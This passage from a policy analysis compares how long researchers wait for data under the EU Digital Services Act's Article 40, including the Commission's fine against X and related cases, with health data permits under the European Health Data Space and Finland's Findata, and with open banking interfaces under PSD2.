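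But the guidance can't be the whole explanation. A team that read the Irish document in February and applied at the end of March should have had a decision by late July, yet no application had been approved by mid-September. Either hardly anyone filed a complete application in those weeks, which is plausible given how many university departments have to contribute, or the coordinators were extending their deadlines even for applicants who had the guidance. The published counts don't separate early applications from later ones, so they can't show which happened.

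### Data catalogues and disputes over the word "data"

Applicants also had to justify their need for data without a good description of what the platforms hold. The data catalogues that the law requires started to appear in November 2025, too late for anyone who filed in the first days. Almost a year later, Weller called them underdeveloped and highly superficial, according to Bruns. GESIS plans to monitor the catalogues publicly.

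Platforms' descriptions of the data researchers can request vary a good deal in quality. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) compared several and found that Meta and Google mostly link to existing datasets and interfaces. TikTok, Amazon and Temu publish tables of mostly numerical measures. Zalando offers the widest range of data, including A/B tests and documents about content moderation. Shein describes its data so vaguely that researchers may be able to ask for more than the company intended.

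A catalogue that only links to existing tools gives applicants for internal data little help, because they need to know what those tools leave out. Such a catalogue probably also makes refusals more likely. One of the Dutch team's five failings, for example, was that it had not justified its choice of data and time frame.

The thin catalogues stem from a disagreement about what counts as data, a word that neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines. Annabell also analysed ten submissions that companies made to the Commission's consultation on the draft regulation in late 2024. Booking.com and Amazon wanted the term to cover only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data at all. Meta insisted that a company should not have to create new data for researchers, for example by building software to record something it does not yet measure.

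Meta's position is close to a ground that the law recognises, since a platform can ask for an amendment if it does not have the data. The narrow definition that Booking.com and Amazon proposed is harder to reconcile with the Commission's examples, which include changelogs. It would also exclude much of what qualitative researchers study. The Dutch team, for example, requested TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines, which are text documents rather than data tables.

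These disputes may have discouraged some applicants or made their requests vaguer, but they could not yet have blocked delivery, because no platform had received a reasoned request. For the same reason, the first year produced no delivery times, no amendment requests and no test of whether a platform must provide data during mediation. The missing data is not evidence that platforms disobey reasoned requests, or that they will comply with them.

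Platforms' early statements suggest that some will resist sharing internal data. In meetings with Pierri and colleagues, several were reluctant to share data directly, and one suggestion was that researchers should state their hypotheses and let the company test them. The researchers objected that company research often favours the company. They cited studies that outside academics carried out with Meta around the 2020 US presidential election. Those studies did not reveal temporary changes to the algorithms, so they made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they usually are.

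## Public platform data, and how long a penalty takes

Under Article 40(12) of the DSA, researchers who need only the data any user can see on a platform apply to the company itself rather than to a Digital Services Coordinator. The company both judges the application and supplies the data. This rule began to apply to X in August 2023, more than two years before the procedure for internal data opened, and has already led to approvals, refusals, lawsuits and a fine.

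### A duty with no number of days

The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025), which fined X for breaking this rule and two others, sets out who qualifies. Applicants must meet the same conditions on independence, funding, data security and necessity as for internal data. They must use the data solely for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. They do not have to belong to a research organisation or work in the EU.

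The platform must give researchers access "without undue delay". Neither the DSA nor the decision against X sets a number of days. The Commission did treat some delays as undue: almost five months without an approval, silences of more than a month, and approvals that X held back and sent out in batches. But a researcher who has waited three weeks still can't tell whether the platform is late.

X complained that the provisions were vague and that the Commission had given no guidance. The Commission answered that companies must work out what new duties require before those duties apply, and that X had close to two decades of experience giving researchers data. This answer is convincing in X's case, because its delays were long by any standard, but it is less help to a platform that takes five weeks and wants to know whether that is legal.

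### How X handled applications

For the first ten weeks, X had no procedure for researchers. It offered them its commercial API, which lets software retrieve posts automatically. A tier large enough for most serious research cost $5,000 a month. X later told the Commission that researchers could also have written to a general email address for questions about the EU, but none of the researchers the Commission interviewed had known of any way to apply for free access.

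On 12 October 2023 the Commission sent X a request for information that covered researcher access. This led X to put an application form online four weeks later, without any penalty. But X received 143 applications by the end of the year and approved none before 26 January 2024. By 8 May 2024, 12 researchers had access. X had approved 4.7% of the applications it had decided, which implies about 255 decisions if each approval covered one researcher.

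From January 2024, X usually sent refusals about seven days after the application, in a standard email that named a condition without explaining how the applicant had failed to meet it. Approvals took much longer. Everyone X approved on 22 April had applied more than two months earlier. The European Commission concluded that X was artificially delaying some API approvals, because they all went out on just two dates. About 95% of X's decisions were refusals, so its average response time would have looked short despite the slow approvals.

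X treated an application as withdrawn if the applicant took more than two weeks to answer a message, but it repeatedly left applicants without a reply for over a month. One applicant from outside the EU answered several rounds of questions over four months. X then rejected the application because of the applicant's location, which it had known from the start. Only three employees reviewed applications, all part-time.

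Delays continued after X approved researchers. X limited them to a million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter had given academics for free, and told them about the limit only when it approved them. Anyone who needed more had to negotiate after their access period, normally about six months, had begun. One researcher who received access in January was still negotiating in March, and his access was due to end in June although his project ran until September 2026. The Commission found the limit unlawful where it kept researchers from data they needed. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that the Commission found a breach on every complaint except the length of access.

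The vetting also changed what people studied. X often refused projects because they were not "solely" about systemic risks in the EU. The Commission thinks "solely" limits how researchers use the data, and that a project may also look at other countries if the comparison helps explain a risk in the EU. One successful applicant deliberately narrowed their proposal so that X could not reject it. X still asked three times for confirmation that the project concerned election misinformation rather than misinformation in general.

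Posts that contain disinformation or hate speech, and the fake accounts that spread them, often disappear within weeks. If approval is delayed until April, a researcher may no longer be able to retrieve what people saw in February.

Scraping, which means collecting web pages with software, would let researchers avoid the queue. X's terms of service banned scraping without prior written consent. The Commission decided that applying this ban to qualifying researchers contradicts Article 40(12). Marsh and Seiling read the decision as allowing these researchers to scrape without asking first, because waiting for permission could itself be an undue delay. X may still detect and block them, and they would then have to show that they qualify. For researchers willing to take that risk, this may be the most useful part of the decision, since they would not have to wait for approval.

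### Approvals and refusals by platform

For other platforms, the public counts come mostly from volunteers. Researchers can report their applications through the DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory's *DSA40 Data Access Tracker*, which two German research institutes, the European New School and the Weizenbaum Institute, run. Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* reports that the tracker had 46 applications, of which platforms had approved 20 and rejected 14. TikTok had approved 11 of its 13, and X had rejected 11 of its 23.

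The project's staff gave different proportions in a March 2026 talk, according to notes by Bruns (2026), *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*. They said X rejected about three quarters of applications and TikTok approved about three quarters. The talk may have left out undecided applications to X, or the two sets of figures may come from different dates. With so few cases, a handful of new reports can change the percentages considerably.

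The tracker probably understates the rejection rate. Its coordinator, LK Seiling, thinks so too, because reporting is voluntary. X's own figures also suggest this, with a rejection rate of 95% up to May 2024, well above either figure from the tracker. However, the tracker also includes later applications, which X may have treated better. According to Bruns, platforms now report to the EU how many requests they receive and approve, which should eventually give a better basis for calculating rejection rates than a volunteer survey.

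*Post-Post-API Age* (2025), which draws on 180 survey responses and 19 interviews, also reports less favourable results. Most respondents who had applied for public data had been rejected or had heard nothing. Many others had never applied because they did not know about the programmes, disliked the application or the terms, or did not want the data on offer. Approval rates do not include these people. In the X case, several researchers told the Commission that they had not bothered to apply after hearing how colleagues had fared.

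TikTok's high approval rate is also weak evidence of what data researchers then receive. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*, compared what users see with what researchers can retrieve. Tech Policy Press' *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* describes how such a comparison works. Bekavac and Mayer ran controlled accounts during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, and recorded every post that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed showed them. They then searched for those posts in the Meta Content Library and TikTok's research API. The official tools limited which posts researchers could get, removed some of the information attached to them, and restricted how researchers could work with the rest.

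This is a good test because it starts from posts known to be public. A researcher who used only the official tool could not tell what was missing. A few controlled accounts cannot show how much is missing for users in general, but they do show that the tools do not return everything a user can see.

LinkedIn's programme is even harder to judge from outside. Democracy Reporting International (2025), a non-profit that studies online debate around elections, told the Commission that LinkedIn's application form does not specify which API successful applicants will use. The non-profit could find only one public LinkedIn API built for regulatory compliance, and it gives users their own data, which is no substitute for other people's public posts.

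### From the opening of the X case to a date for compliance

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023. In July 2024 it issued preliminary findings, which set out suspected breaches and let the company respond before the final decision. It imposed the fine 17 months later.

| Date | Step | Months since opening |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 | Commission opens proceedings | 0 |
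| 12 July 2024 | Preliminary findings | 7 |
| 5 December 2025 | Fine, and order to write an action plan | 24 |
| 15 July 2026 | Commission accepts the plan and sets six months to implement it | 31 |
| Mid-January 2027 | X's measures due | 37 |

X therefore had no deadline for fixing researcher access until almost 31 months after the case opened. By that deadline, researchers will have waited more than 40 months since the duty began to apply to X on 28 August 2023.

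The Commission fined X €120 million: €45 million for the blue "verified" badge that anyone could buy, €35 million for its faulty archive of advertisements and €40 million for researcher access. The researcher access portion works out at about €48,000 for each day of the breach up to the decision. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission treated the law's novelty as a mitigating factor, because this was its first decision of the kind.

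The decision gave X 90 working days to end the breach over the badge, but for researcher access X only had to produce an action plan in that time. The difference comes from a special procedure in Article 75 of the DSA for duties that apply only to the largest services. According to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025), the European Board for Digital Services, where the national coordinators sit, has a month to comment on the plan. The Commission then has another month to decide and set a reasonable period for carrying it out.

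The plan was due in mid-April 2026, so under this timetable a decision would have been due in mid-June, 30 months after the opening. The Board gave its opinion on 15 June and the Commission accepted the plan on 15 July, 31 months after the opening, according to Reuters' *EU accepts action plan by Elon Musk's X to become more transparent*. Most of that time was spent on the investigation, for which the DSA sets no limit. The steps with time limits took about seven months, and the law allowed the Commission and the Board two months in total for their part.

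In its action plan, X promised to screen applications faster, give access free of charge and stop banning eligible researchers from scraping, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The announcement does not specify how many days screening will take. After the six months, X must submit an independent audit of the changes and carry out any recommendations.

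The Board considered the changes only partially adequate. It thought the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, were insufficient to address the breaches. The Commission accepted the plan anyway but told X to take several points into account. The Board's objection is serious because the audit is supposed to establish whether researchers get data. X could pass a weak audit with a new form and new internal guidelines while applicants still waited for months, as they did after X introduced its first form in 2023.

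The Commission can also impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover or income. Under the decision, X risks these payments over researcher access if it submits no action plan, if the Commission rejects the plan, or if X carries it out badly. A delay in giving a particular researcher data does not itself trigger them. The Commission's July announcement mentions no such payment. Now that the Commission has accepted the plan, any payment would most likely follow the audit.

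By early December 2026, X still had more than a month left to put the plan into effect, and there was no good evidence that researchers' access had improved. The tracker figures from March 2026 were still poor for X, but they mix applications from before and after the fine. A useful test would compare applications filed after mid-January 2027 with earlier ones, looking at how many X approves and how long it takes.

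**The court case.** X, xAI Holdings and Elon Musk each appealed to the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. In a statement quoted in GB News' *Elon Musk's X takes EU to court over £105m censorship fine*, X accused the Commission of a superficial investigation and "a tortured interpretation of the obligations". EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises xAI Holdings' eight arguments, most of which concern who is liable, the company's rights of defence and the amount of the fine. The seventh is that the Commission read duties into Article 40(12) that are not there.

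The seventh argument matters most to researchers because, if the court accepted it, they might lose the Commission's support on scraping or data limits, on other platforms as well as X. The Commission's reading of the access rule could survive if the court instead annulled the decision because the fine was miscalculated. The appeals did not stop work on the action plan, but while they are pending, the decision allows the companies to cover the fine with a financial guarantee instead of a provisional payment.

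Other platforms could initially learn little from the decision because the Commission did not publish the text when it imposed the fine. A committee of the US House of Representatives posted a partly redacted copy in January 2026, as part of a campaign against what it calls European censorship. The Commission published its own version in May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). Article 40(12) sets no deadline in days, so the Commission's explanation of what counts as undue delay was the closest thing to a standard. That explanation became officially available 33 months after the duty began to apply to X.

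### Meta, TikTok and AliExpress

The Commission asked 17 large platforms early on how they were complying with Article 40(12), according to Jaursch, Ohme and Klinger in *Joint paper by the Weizenbaum Institute, European University Viadrina and SNV*. In 2024 the Commission opened cases against TikTok (19 February), AliExpress (14 March), Facebook and Instagram (30 April) and Temu (31 October), and each case covered researcher access.

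On 24 October 2025, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had both failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Reaching that view took 20 months for TikTok and almost 18 for Meta, compared with seven for X. If both cases then moved at the speed of the X case, final decisions would come around March 2027 and the companies' measures would be due around April 2028.

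Meta rejected the finding. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding. Its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, describes only changes to how users report illegal content and contest moderation decisions. It does not mention researcher access, which was part of the same preliminary findings. Meta has four months to make the changes for users, but the settlement sets no comparable deadline for researcher access.

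TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards for user data would put the DSA in direct tension with the GDPR, and asked regulators to explain how a company could comply with both. The concern is reasonable for some requests. A public post can reveal someone's religion or health, and a dataset of millions of posts makes those people easier to find than a feed does. If a careless research team leaks the data, TikTok may have to explain why it shared it.

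The DSA already partly addresses privacy concerns. Applicants must show that they can protect personal data, and under Recital 98, platforms should anonymise or pseudonymise the data unless that would make the research impossible. This suggests that a platform with privacy concerns should first change the form in which it provides the data. The Commission took a similar position when X refused researchers outside the EU on data protection grounds. According to Marsh and Seiling, it said that Article 40(12) contains no such restriction and that X itself must ensure any transfer abroad complies with the GDPR.

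The EU's data protection authorities have been less helpful. On 17 September 2026, their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which has sections on advertising, recommendation systems, the protection of minors and several other subjects, but no section on Article 40. TikTok can therefore still say that nobody has fully answered its question. Marsh and Seiling expect platforms to rely more on data protection and independence when they refuse applicants, now that the Commission has rejected X's arguments about affiliation and location.

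AliExpress settled in June 2025, when the Commission made the company's commitments binding, including one to give researchers access to public data. That was 15 months after the case opened, about half the time it took to reach an accepted plan with X. Commitments are faster partly because the company does not have to admit a breach and the Commission does not have to prove one, but the company helps to write its own obligations. The Commission later fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*), so the fine does not show whether the company kept its promises to researchers.

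### Researchers' own lawsuits

A researcher who needs data for an election can't wait for a case that takes three years. Democracy Reporting International took X to court in Berlin instead. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, the organization lost a first case, about online debate and elections in Germany, because the court thought it had waited too long to sue, but it won a later one.

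The first case failed because of a rule for interim proceedings, in which a court can order something quickly before a full trial. German courts expect applicants to act fast too, and an applicant who waits more than one or two months after learning of the problem may appear not to consider it urgent.

This rule is hard to apply to a duty with no fixed deadline. Suppose a researcher applies to X on 1 March, hears nothing for five weeks, and then answers questions until X refuses on 1 July. The researcher would argue that the problem became clear only when X refused. X could reply that the delay was obvious in April, and that a lawsuit in July comes too late. If the law required a decision within 30 days, both sides would know that X was late as of 31 March, and the researcher could plan around that date.

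Until then, applicants have to keep their own record. X's applicants did not get a receipt or a copy of their answers from the form, and one researcher waited 13 days for a copy. It makes sense to save a dated copy of the completed form, ask in writing for a decision by a specific day, and talk to a lawyer within the first month without a reply.

Lawsuits also cost money, and a platform may sue in return. The Commission noted that X had brought cases against civil society researchers who criticised it. An order in favour of one organisation doesn't oblige the platform to change its form, staffing or data limits for everyone else. In February 2026, Marsh and Seiling still considered it unclear which route researchers should take against an unfounded refusal.

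The Commission has much better access to evidence than a single applicant, who sees only their own wait. It could demand X's internal checklists and the dates of every application, which is how it discovered that X had sent its approvals in batches. Researchers can now cite the published decision in court, but probably not the files behind it. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) notes that the Commission generally presumes that the evidence it collects should stay confidential.

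## Health data: applying for a permit, and Finland's record with a similar time limit

Under the DSA, the coordinator sets the delivery date for internal platform data case by case. Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which the EU adopted in February 2025 to create the European Health Data Space, instead gives holders of health data three months to deliver it. Its rules on research use apply from 26 March 2029, and for five categories of data only from 26 March 2031, so nobody has applied under them yet. Finland has had a comparable national law since 2019, with a three-month limit on decisions, and its record gives some idea of what to expect.

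### From application to analysis

Each member state must designate at least one health data access body, a public authority that decides on applications. This body also collects the data from the holders, prepares them and gives researchers a place to analyse them. A Digital Services Coordinator only decides on applications, and the platform provides the data. For health data, more of the total wait will therefore depend on a public authority's staff and budget.

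Article 67 allows anyone to apply, including a company. The purpose matters more than the applicant's employer. Article 53 allows scientific research that contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care, medicines and medical devices, and this includes training and testing algorithms. Article 54 prohibits some uses, such as advertising or raising people's insurance premiums.

In the application, the team names everyone who will see the data and describes the data, safeguards and computing power it needs. Researchers get anonymous data by default. If they want pseudonymised records, in which a code replaces each patient's identity, they must explain why anonymous data is not enough. A team that needs data from several countries files one application, and the access body in each country decides on its part of the application.

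The access body must issue a data permit if the application meets the criteria and the body considers the security risks sufficiently mitigated. The permit lists the data, the people, the fees and the duration. The access body then asks the data holder for the data "immediately". The holder delivers the data to the access body, which puts them in a secure processing environment. Researchers work there and can download only results without personal data, after the access body has reviewed them.

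The access body, rather than the holder, decides what protection trade secrets need. It can attach conditions to the permit, such as a contract between the holder and the researcher. If no condition would deal with a serious risk to the secrets, it must refuse access to those data and explain why.

### How long the law allows

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Extension | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
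| Complete a faulty application | Applicant | 4 weeks | None | Article 68(4) |
| Issue or refuse the permit | Access body | 3 months from a complete application | 3 months | Article 68(4) |
| Deliver the data to the access body | Holder | 3 months from the body's request | 3 months | Article 60(2) |
| Make the data available to the researcher | Access body | 2 months from receiving the data | Any longer period the body specifies | Article 68(7) |

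If everyone uses all the time allowed but nobody gets an extension, the researcher waits eight months. The two three-month extensions raise this to 14 months. A researcher whose application is complete on 2 April 2029 would get the data by early December 2029 without extensions, or by early June 2030 with both.

The process can legally take longer than 14 months, because the access body can extend its own deadline for the last step. There is no minimum, so a quick access body and a well-organised data holder could finish in weeks.

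Two groups of applications have different time limits. Public bodies with a legal mandate in public health get a decision within two months, or three with an extension, which reduces their ordinary total to seven months. The second group is applications that concern only a "trusted health data holder", which has its own secure environment and the expertise to assess applications. Under what Article 72 calls a simplified procedure, the holder has two months to propose a decision and the access body has another two to make it, a month more than in the ordinary procedure. Any time saved probably comes after the decision, because the trusted holder prepares the data and gives access itself.

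Researchers can wait more than three months for a decision even without an extension, because the limit starts only once the application is complete, and Article 68 sets no deadline for the access body to check that it is. Suppose a researcher applies on 2 April, the body asks for a missing document on 1 June, and the researcher sends it on 8 June. The body then has until 8 September to decide, more than five months after the researcher applied.

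The access body must at least tell the applicant what is missing and let them supply it. A similar rule would have helped the Dutch team that applied for TikTok's data.

The access body can also cite the number of applications it has received as a reason for an extension. Unlike the US Freedom of Information Act, Article 68 does not require it to be making progress on its backlog, so an understaffed access body could extend most of its decisions year after year. The access body must give the applicant its reasons as soon as possible. Article 60 allows the data holder an extension if the case is merely "justified" and doesn't require anyone to tell the researcher.

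### A holder that delivers late

If a holder misses its deadline, the access body must notify it and hear its side within at most four weeks. Article 63 then lets the body charge a periodic penalty payment for each day of delay, without having to prove that the holder meant to obstruct the research. This should make the penalty much easier to use than one that depends on showing bad faith.

It should also be faster than the DSA's penalties. An access body records when it asked for the data and when they arrived, so it can establish a delay without a long investigation like the one into X.

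Each access body sets the daily penalty under national law, so the same delay may cost a hospital far more in one country than in another. The Commission has until 26 March 2032 to issue guidelines on penalties, three years after the first data holders can incur them.

The access body can impose a fine as well as, or instead of, the daily payment. The maximum is €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and it doubles if the holder ignores an enforcement measure. Member states may decide whether and how far these fines apply to public bodies. This could exempt many public hospitals and national registries from the fines, although the daily payment under Article 63 is a separate power.

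If a data holder repeatedly fails to cooperate, the access body can also bar it from applying for other holders' data for up to five years. It must still supply its own data during that time. This sanction could hurt a university hospital more than a fine would, because its researchers need data from elsewhere, but it would have little effect on a private clinic that does no research.

Delivered data sometimes have to be replaced. *User journeys in cross-European secondary use of health data* (Forster, Garcia Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) describes a project on heart disease and diabetes that used national registers in Denmark, Finland, France and Norway. In two of the countries, quality checks found problems that meant data had to be extracted again. Article 60 sets no separate deadline for replacing faulty data, so an access body would have to decide whether such data count as "the requested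 electronic health data".

### An access body that misses its own limit

Articles 63 and 64 provide penalties for data holders and researchers but none for access bodies. An applicant who has heard nothing can complain under Article 81, but the complaint goes to a health data access body, quite possibly the same one that missed the deadline. That body must report on the complaint's progress but has no deadline for resolving it. The applicant can still go to court under national law.

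The European Commission's original proposal of May 2022 would have required the permit to be issued if the access body failed to decide in time. The final Article 68 contains no such clause, so an applicant gains nothing when the body misses the deadline.

The most likely reason for the change is that the data are so sensitive. An access body that has not read an application cannot know whether the applicant could identify patients or whether the project needs their records. There is also a practical difficulty, because a permit has to specify the datasets, their format, the authorised people and the fees, and none of these is decided just because a deadline passes. The data holder would not know what to send until the access body had done much of the overdue work.

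Even with automatic approval, however, researchers would have had to work in the secure environment rather than copy records to their own computers. The 2022 clause would also have given access bodies a strong reason to refuse weak applications promptly. Without it, they are under pressure mainly from publicity. Every two years, each body must publish the average number of days between applications and access to the data. This figure includes the time taken to deliver the data, but an average can hide a few very long waits, and the first reports may not appear until 2031.

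### How long Findata takes to decide

Finland's Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data came into force in May 2019 and created Findata, a central permit authority. Researchers had to apply to Findata to combine data from several public holders or to use data from private care providers. A hospital could still grant access to its own data. The Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Usein kysyttyä* ("Frequently asked") promised researchers centralised decisions, readily combined data and deadlines for supplying them.

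Findata must decide within three months of receiving all the information it needs, according to Suomi.fi, the Finnish government's service portal. The time limit therefore starts at the same point as under the EU regulation.

The system started badly. In its first year, Findata received 411 applications and made 265 decisions, while giving priority to Covid-related data needs. That left up to 146 applications undecided, depending on how many were withdrawn. TEHDAS's *Finland country visit factsheet* (2023), from a European project that did preparatory work for the new regulation, mentions earlier waits of up to 14 months. By April 2023, Findata was checking applications within a week and taking three to four months on average to decide.

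In 2024 Findata took a median of 82 days to make a decision, and its fastest decision took ten, according to *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025), in which the company Quantify Research relays Findata's review of the year. Findata received 316 applications and made 340 decisions, so its backlog shrank.

A longest wait, an average and a median are not really comparable, but the improvement is too large to be explained by the different measures alone. New applicants probably waited longer than the 2024 median of 82 days. Of the 340 decisions, only 114 were new permits, while 183 were amendments to existing permits, which may just extend a permit's validity.

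A median of 82 days also implies that Findata decided at least half of the cases within three months. The share decided on time could still have been 55% or 95%, a difference that matters a good deal to a researcher planning a project. An authority that reports only a median can make many decisions very late without outsiders noticing.

Waits shortened partly because Findata got past its start-up problems. In *European health regulations reduce registry-based research*, Brück, Sanmark and colleagues (2024) found that Findata's permits for data from university hospitals fell from 141 to 99 in 2023. They think applications had piled up while Findata was setting up its systems and policies, and that the fall may mean it had cleared the backlog. Findata also received 23% fewer applications in 2024 than in the first year. The one-week check probably helped too, because applicants lose far less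 time if they learn of a missing document after a week rather than two months.

Researchers were waiting up to 14 months even though the three-month limit was already in the law. The limit may have put pressure on Findata to improve, but it did not provide the staff, software and working routines that the new authority needed. Access bodies in other EU countries will face the same problem in 2029, and some will have no earlier permit system to build on.

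### The wait after the permit

Forster and colleagues estimated that researchers starting a project in 2022 could expect to wait about six months for a permit and another six for the data. Their estimate covers all four countries in their project, and the Finnish team used a route that its university had already established, so it doesn't measure Findata's speed. In some of the countries, the data arrived only after 18 months, which left less than six months for the analysis.

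The University of Eastern Finland's *Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data* tells researchers to allow five to 12 months between requesting data and receiving them. If the decision takes three months, the data arrive two to nine months later. So the time to a decision is a poor guide to the total wait, even when the authority meets its deadline.

Finland could also keep most of its present delays under the EU regulation, which will allow an access body and a data holder to take a total of eight months without an extension and 14 months with both extensions. The regulation should help more in countries where researchers have waited 18 months, provided that access bodies do not routinely give themselves extra time for the last step.

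Some delays come after access begins. Forster and colleagues needed more computing power than the secure environments provided, and the procedure for getting it was slow and unclear. In most of the countries, someone outside the team also had to review every export of results, which caused significant delays. The EU regulation requires this review too, but Article 73 sets no time limit for it. If each review takes a week, a project that exports results 12 times waits almost three months in total.

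The teams saved some time by agreeing on a common format before the data arrived and generating mock patient data in it, which they used to write and test their analysis code. Others waiting for a permit could benefit from doing the same, but they would still have to clean the real data. The teams could not plan that cleaning in advance or reuse another country's solution, because the problems differed so much across the four countries' data.

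### Fees, and studies that did not happen

The fee for a Findata permit depends on how many hours the authority needs to process it. The Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Sosiaali- ja terveysministeriön asetus sosiaali- ja terveysalan tietolupaviranomaisen suoritteiden maksullisuudesta* (2024), a memo on the fees for 2025, gives these prices for applicants in the EU and the wider European Economic Area:

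| Processing time | Standard fee | Researcher-led study with public, non-profit or no outside funding |
|---|---|---|
| Under 7 hours | €300 | €300 |
| 7 to under 14 hours | €1,400 | €700 |
| 14 hours or more | €2,000 | €1,000 |

Applicants from elsewhere pay €3,000. Findata also charges €147 an hour for combining and preparing the data.

The permit is usually a small part of what a researcher pays. According to TEHDAS, about 87% of access fees in 2023 went to the data holders, for extracting and delivering the data, and 13% went to Findata. At that ratio, a researcher who paid Findata €3,000 would pay the holders about €20,000. Findata's income covers little more than a quarter of its annual costs of €3.74 million, and the state pays most of the rest. A country that expected fees to fund its access body would have to charge much more or employ fewer staff.

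The most expensive price band starts at 14 hours of work, roughly two working days, while the median decision took 82 days. Most of the wait is probably spent in a queue or on questions to applicants and data holders, so an authority could become much faster without reading applications less carefully.

Slow and expensive access may have discouraged research. Brück and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of 430 Finnish doctors in which 79% said the permit process had become more complex under the new law, 55% reported delays to their projects, and 42% said such problems had kept them from starting a study. People with complaints are more likely to answer such a survey, and this one took place while Findata was still struggling with its backlog.

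Brück and colleagues estimated the loss by extending the 2015–2019 trend in hospital permits. They calculated that four university hospitals would have issued 587 permits for registry research in 2023 without the new law, but the hospitals issued 234. After adding about 78 for Findata's permits, the researchers put the shortfall at 47%.

This estimate is probably too high. Each Findata permit covered an average of between 2.2 and 2.6 university hospitals, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers count a permit once for each hospital, to allow comparison with figures from before the law. Doing the same here would have given a shortfall of between 26% and 31%. Applicants may also have responded to the paperwork by seeking fewer but larger permits, as the paper acknowledges. The drop was still substantial, and permits for other kinds of medical research did not show the same pattern.

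### Why careful review is worth some delay

Most people whose records end up in a register never agreed to a particular study. The EU regulation gives them a right to opt out, but opting out does not affect existing permits. A permit can last ten years, and the access body can extend it once for up to another ten. If the body approves a project with poor data protection, a patient who opts out the next day may still have data in it for two decades. The body can revoke the permit if the researchers break the rules, but it is much better to find poor protection before approving the project.

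Reviewers do find such weaknesses. The Norwegian team in the four-country project asked for exact dates and detailed diagnosis codes. Someone who knew when a neighbour had been in hospital might have recognised them from that combination, so the team had to change its application. In France, the authorities considered the planned secure environment unsuitable because its foreign ownership increased the risk of a data breach. The French team wanted data on the whole population but settled for a random sample of 12 million people.

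Both examples give good reason not to approve a permit application unread because a deadline has passed, and to allow extra time for an unusual request, though neither shows that a review has to take six months. The drawback of that caution was fairly small, because a study of 12 million people can still answer most questions about common diseases.

Delay also harms patients, though less visibly, because nobody can identify the people whom earlier research would have helped. ICT&health's *Finnish success formula for secure data sharing in healthcare* describes how Finnish researchers have used data from Findata to develop a method for recognising strokes quickly and to study risk factors for lung cancer. If such a project starts a year late, the people who would have benefited in that year miss out.

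Finland has since tried to speed up access with a reform that its parliament passed in November 2025 and that mostly took effect on 1 May 2026. *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*, an account by the Helsinki law firm Dittmar & Indrenius, explains that critics saw the central procedure as a bottleneck. Researchers who need data from several public holders can now apply either to Findata or to each holder separately, and some large public authorities can combine the data themselves.

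Whether the direct route is faster depends on the number of holders. In 2023, a single holder took two to three months to give access, so a researcher who needed data from two of them might well have saved time. A researcher who needs data from ten holders has to wait for the slowest and answer ten sets of questions.

The choice may not last unchanged, because Finland will have to adapt its law to the EU regulation by 2029. But Article 55 lets a country divide the work among several access bodies, and Article 72 lets trusted data holders assess applications for their own data, so Finland may be able to keep part of it.

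## Financial data: access through a permanent interface

The DSA and the health data rules set a new deadline for each application. Open banking laws, which let customers share their bank data with other businesses, set a single date by which every bank must run a working interface. After that date, an authorised business with the customer's consent gets the data in seconds, without an authority having to approve each request.

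These laws serve customers and the companies that compete with banks, and give independent researchers no right of access. They are still a useful comparison because the European deadlines have passed and there is a record of what the banks had ready. In the United States, the deadline was suspended before any bank had to meet it.

### From consent to data

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) has applied since January 2018. Under it, a company whose budgeting app will read bank accounts registers with a national financial regulator, which checks the company's security, management and insurance. The app then identifies itself to each bank with a digital certificate. Once the customer has agreed and logged in, the bank's interface sends the app the account balance and transactions.

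Under PSD2, the bank can't choose which apps to deal with. It can't require a contract, it may block an app only for objective reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report any block to its regulator. The regulator therefore assesses the business behind the app once, and the customer decides whether to share the data.

The technical standards that accompany PSD2, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, limit how long an app can read an account before the customer must confirm their identity again. The limit was originally 90 days and has been 180 since July 2023. Between confirmations, the app can fetch new data up to four times a day without the customer present.

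### What counts as a working interface

The technical standards require the interface to be at least as available and as fast as the bank's own website or app, so a bank whose website is reliable can't comply with an interface that regularly crashes. The interface must also provide the same account information that customers see when they log in directly, except sensitive payment data. Banks must publish quarterly statistics on the availability and speed of both the interface and the website or app.

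This comparison makes some failures easy to prove. If a customer sees 40 transactions on the bank's website but the app receives 31, the app has most of the evidence it needs. Bekavac and Mayer used the same idea to test the TikTok and Meta research tools. But nobody outside a platform company has a complete version of its internal data to compare against.

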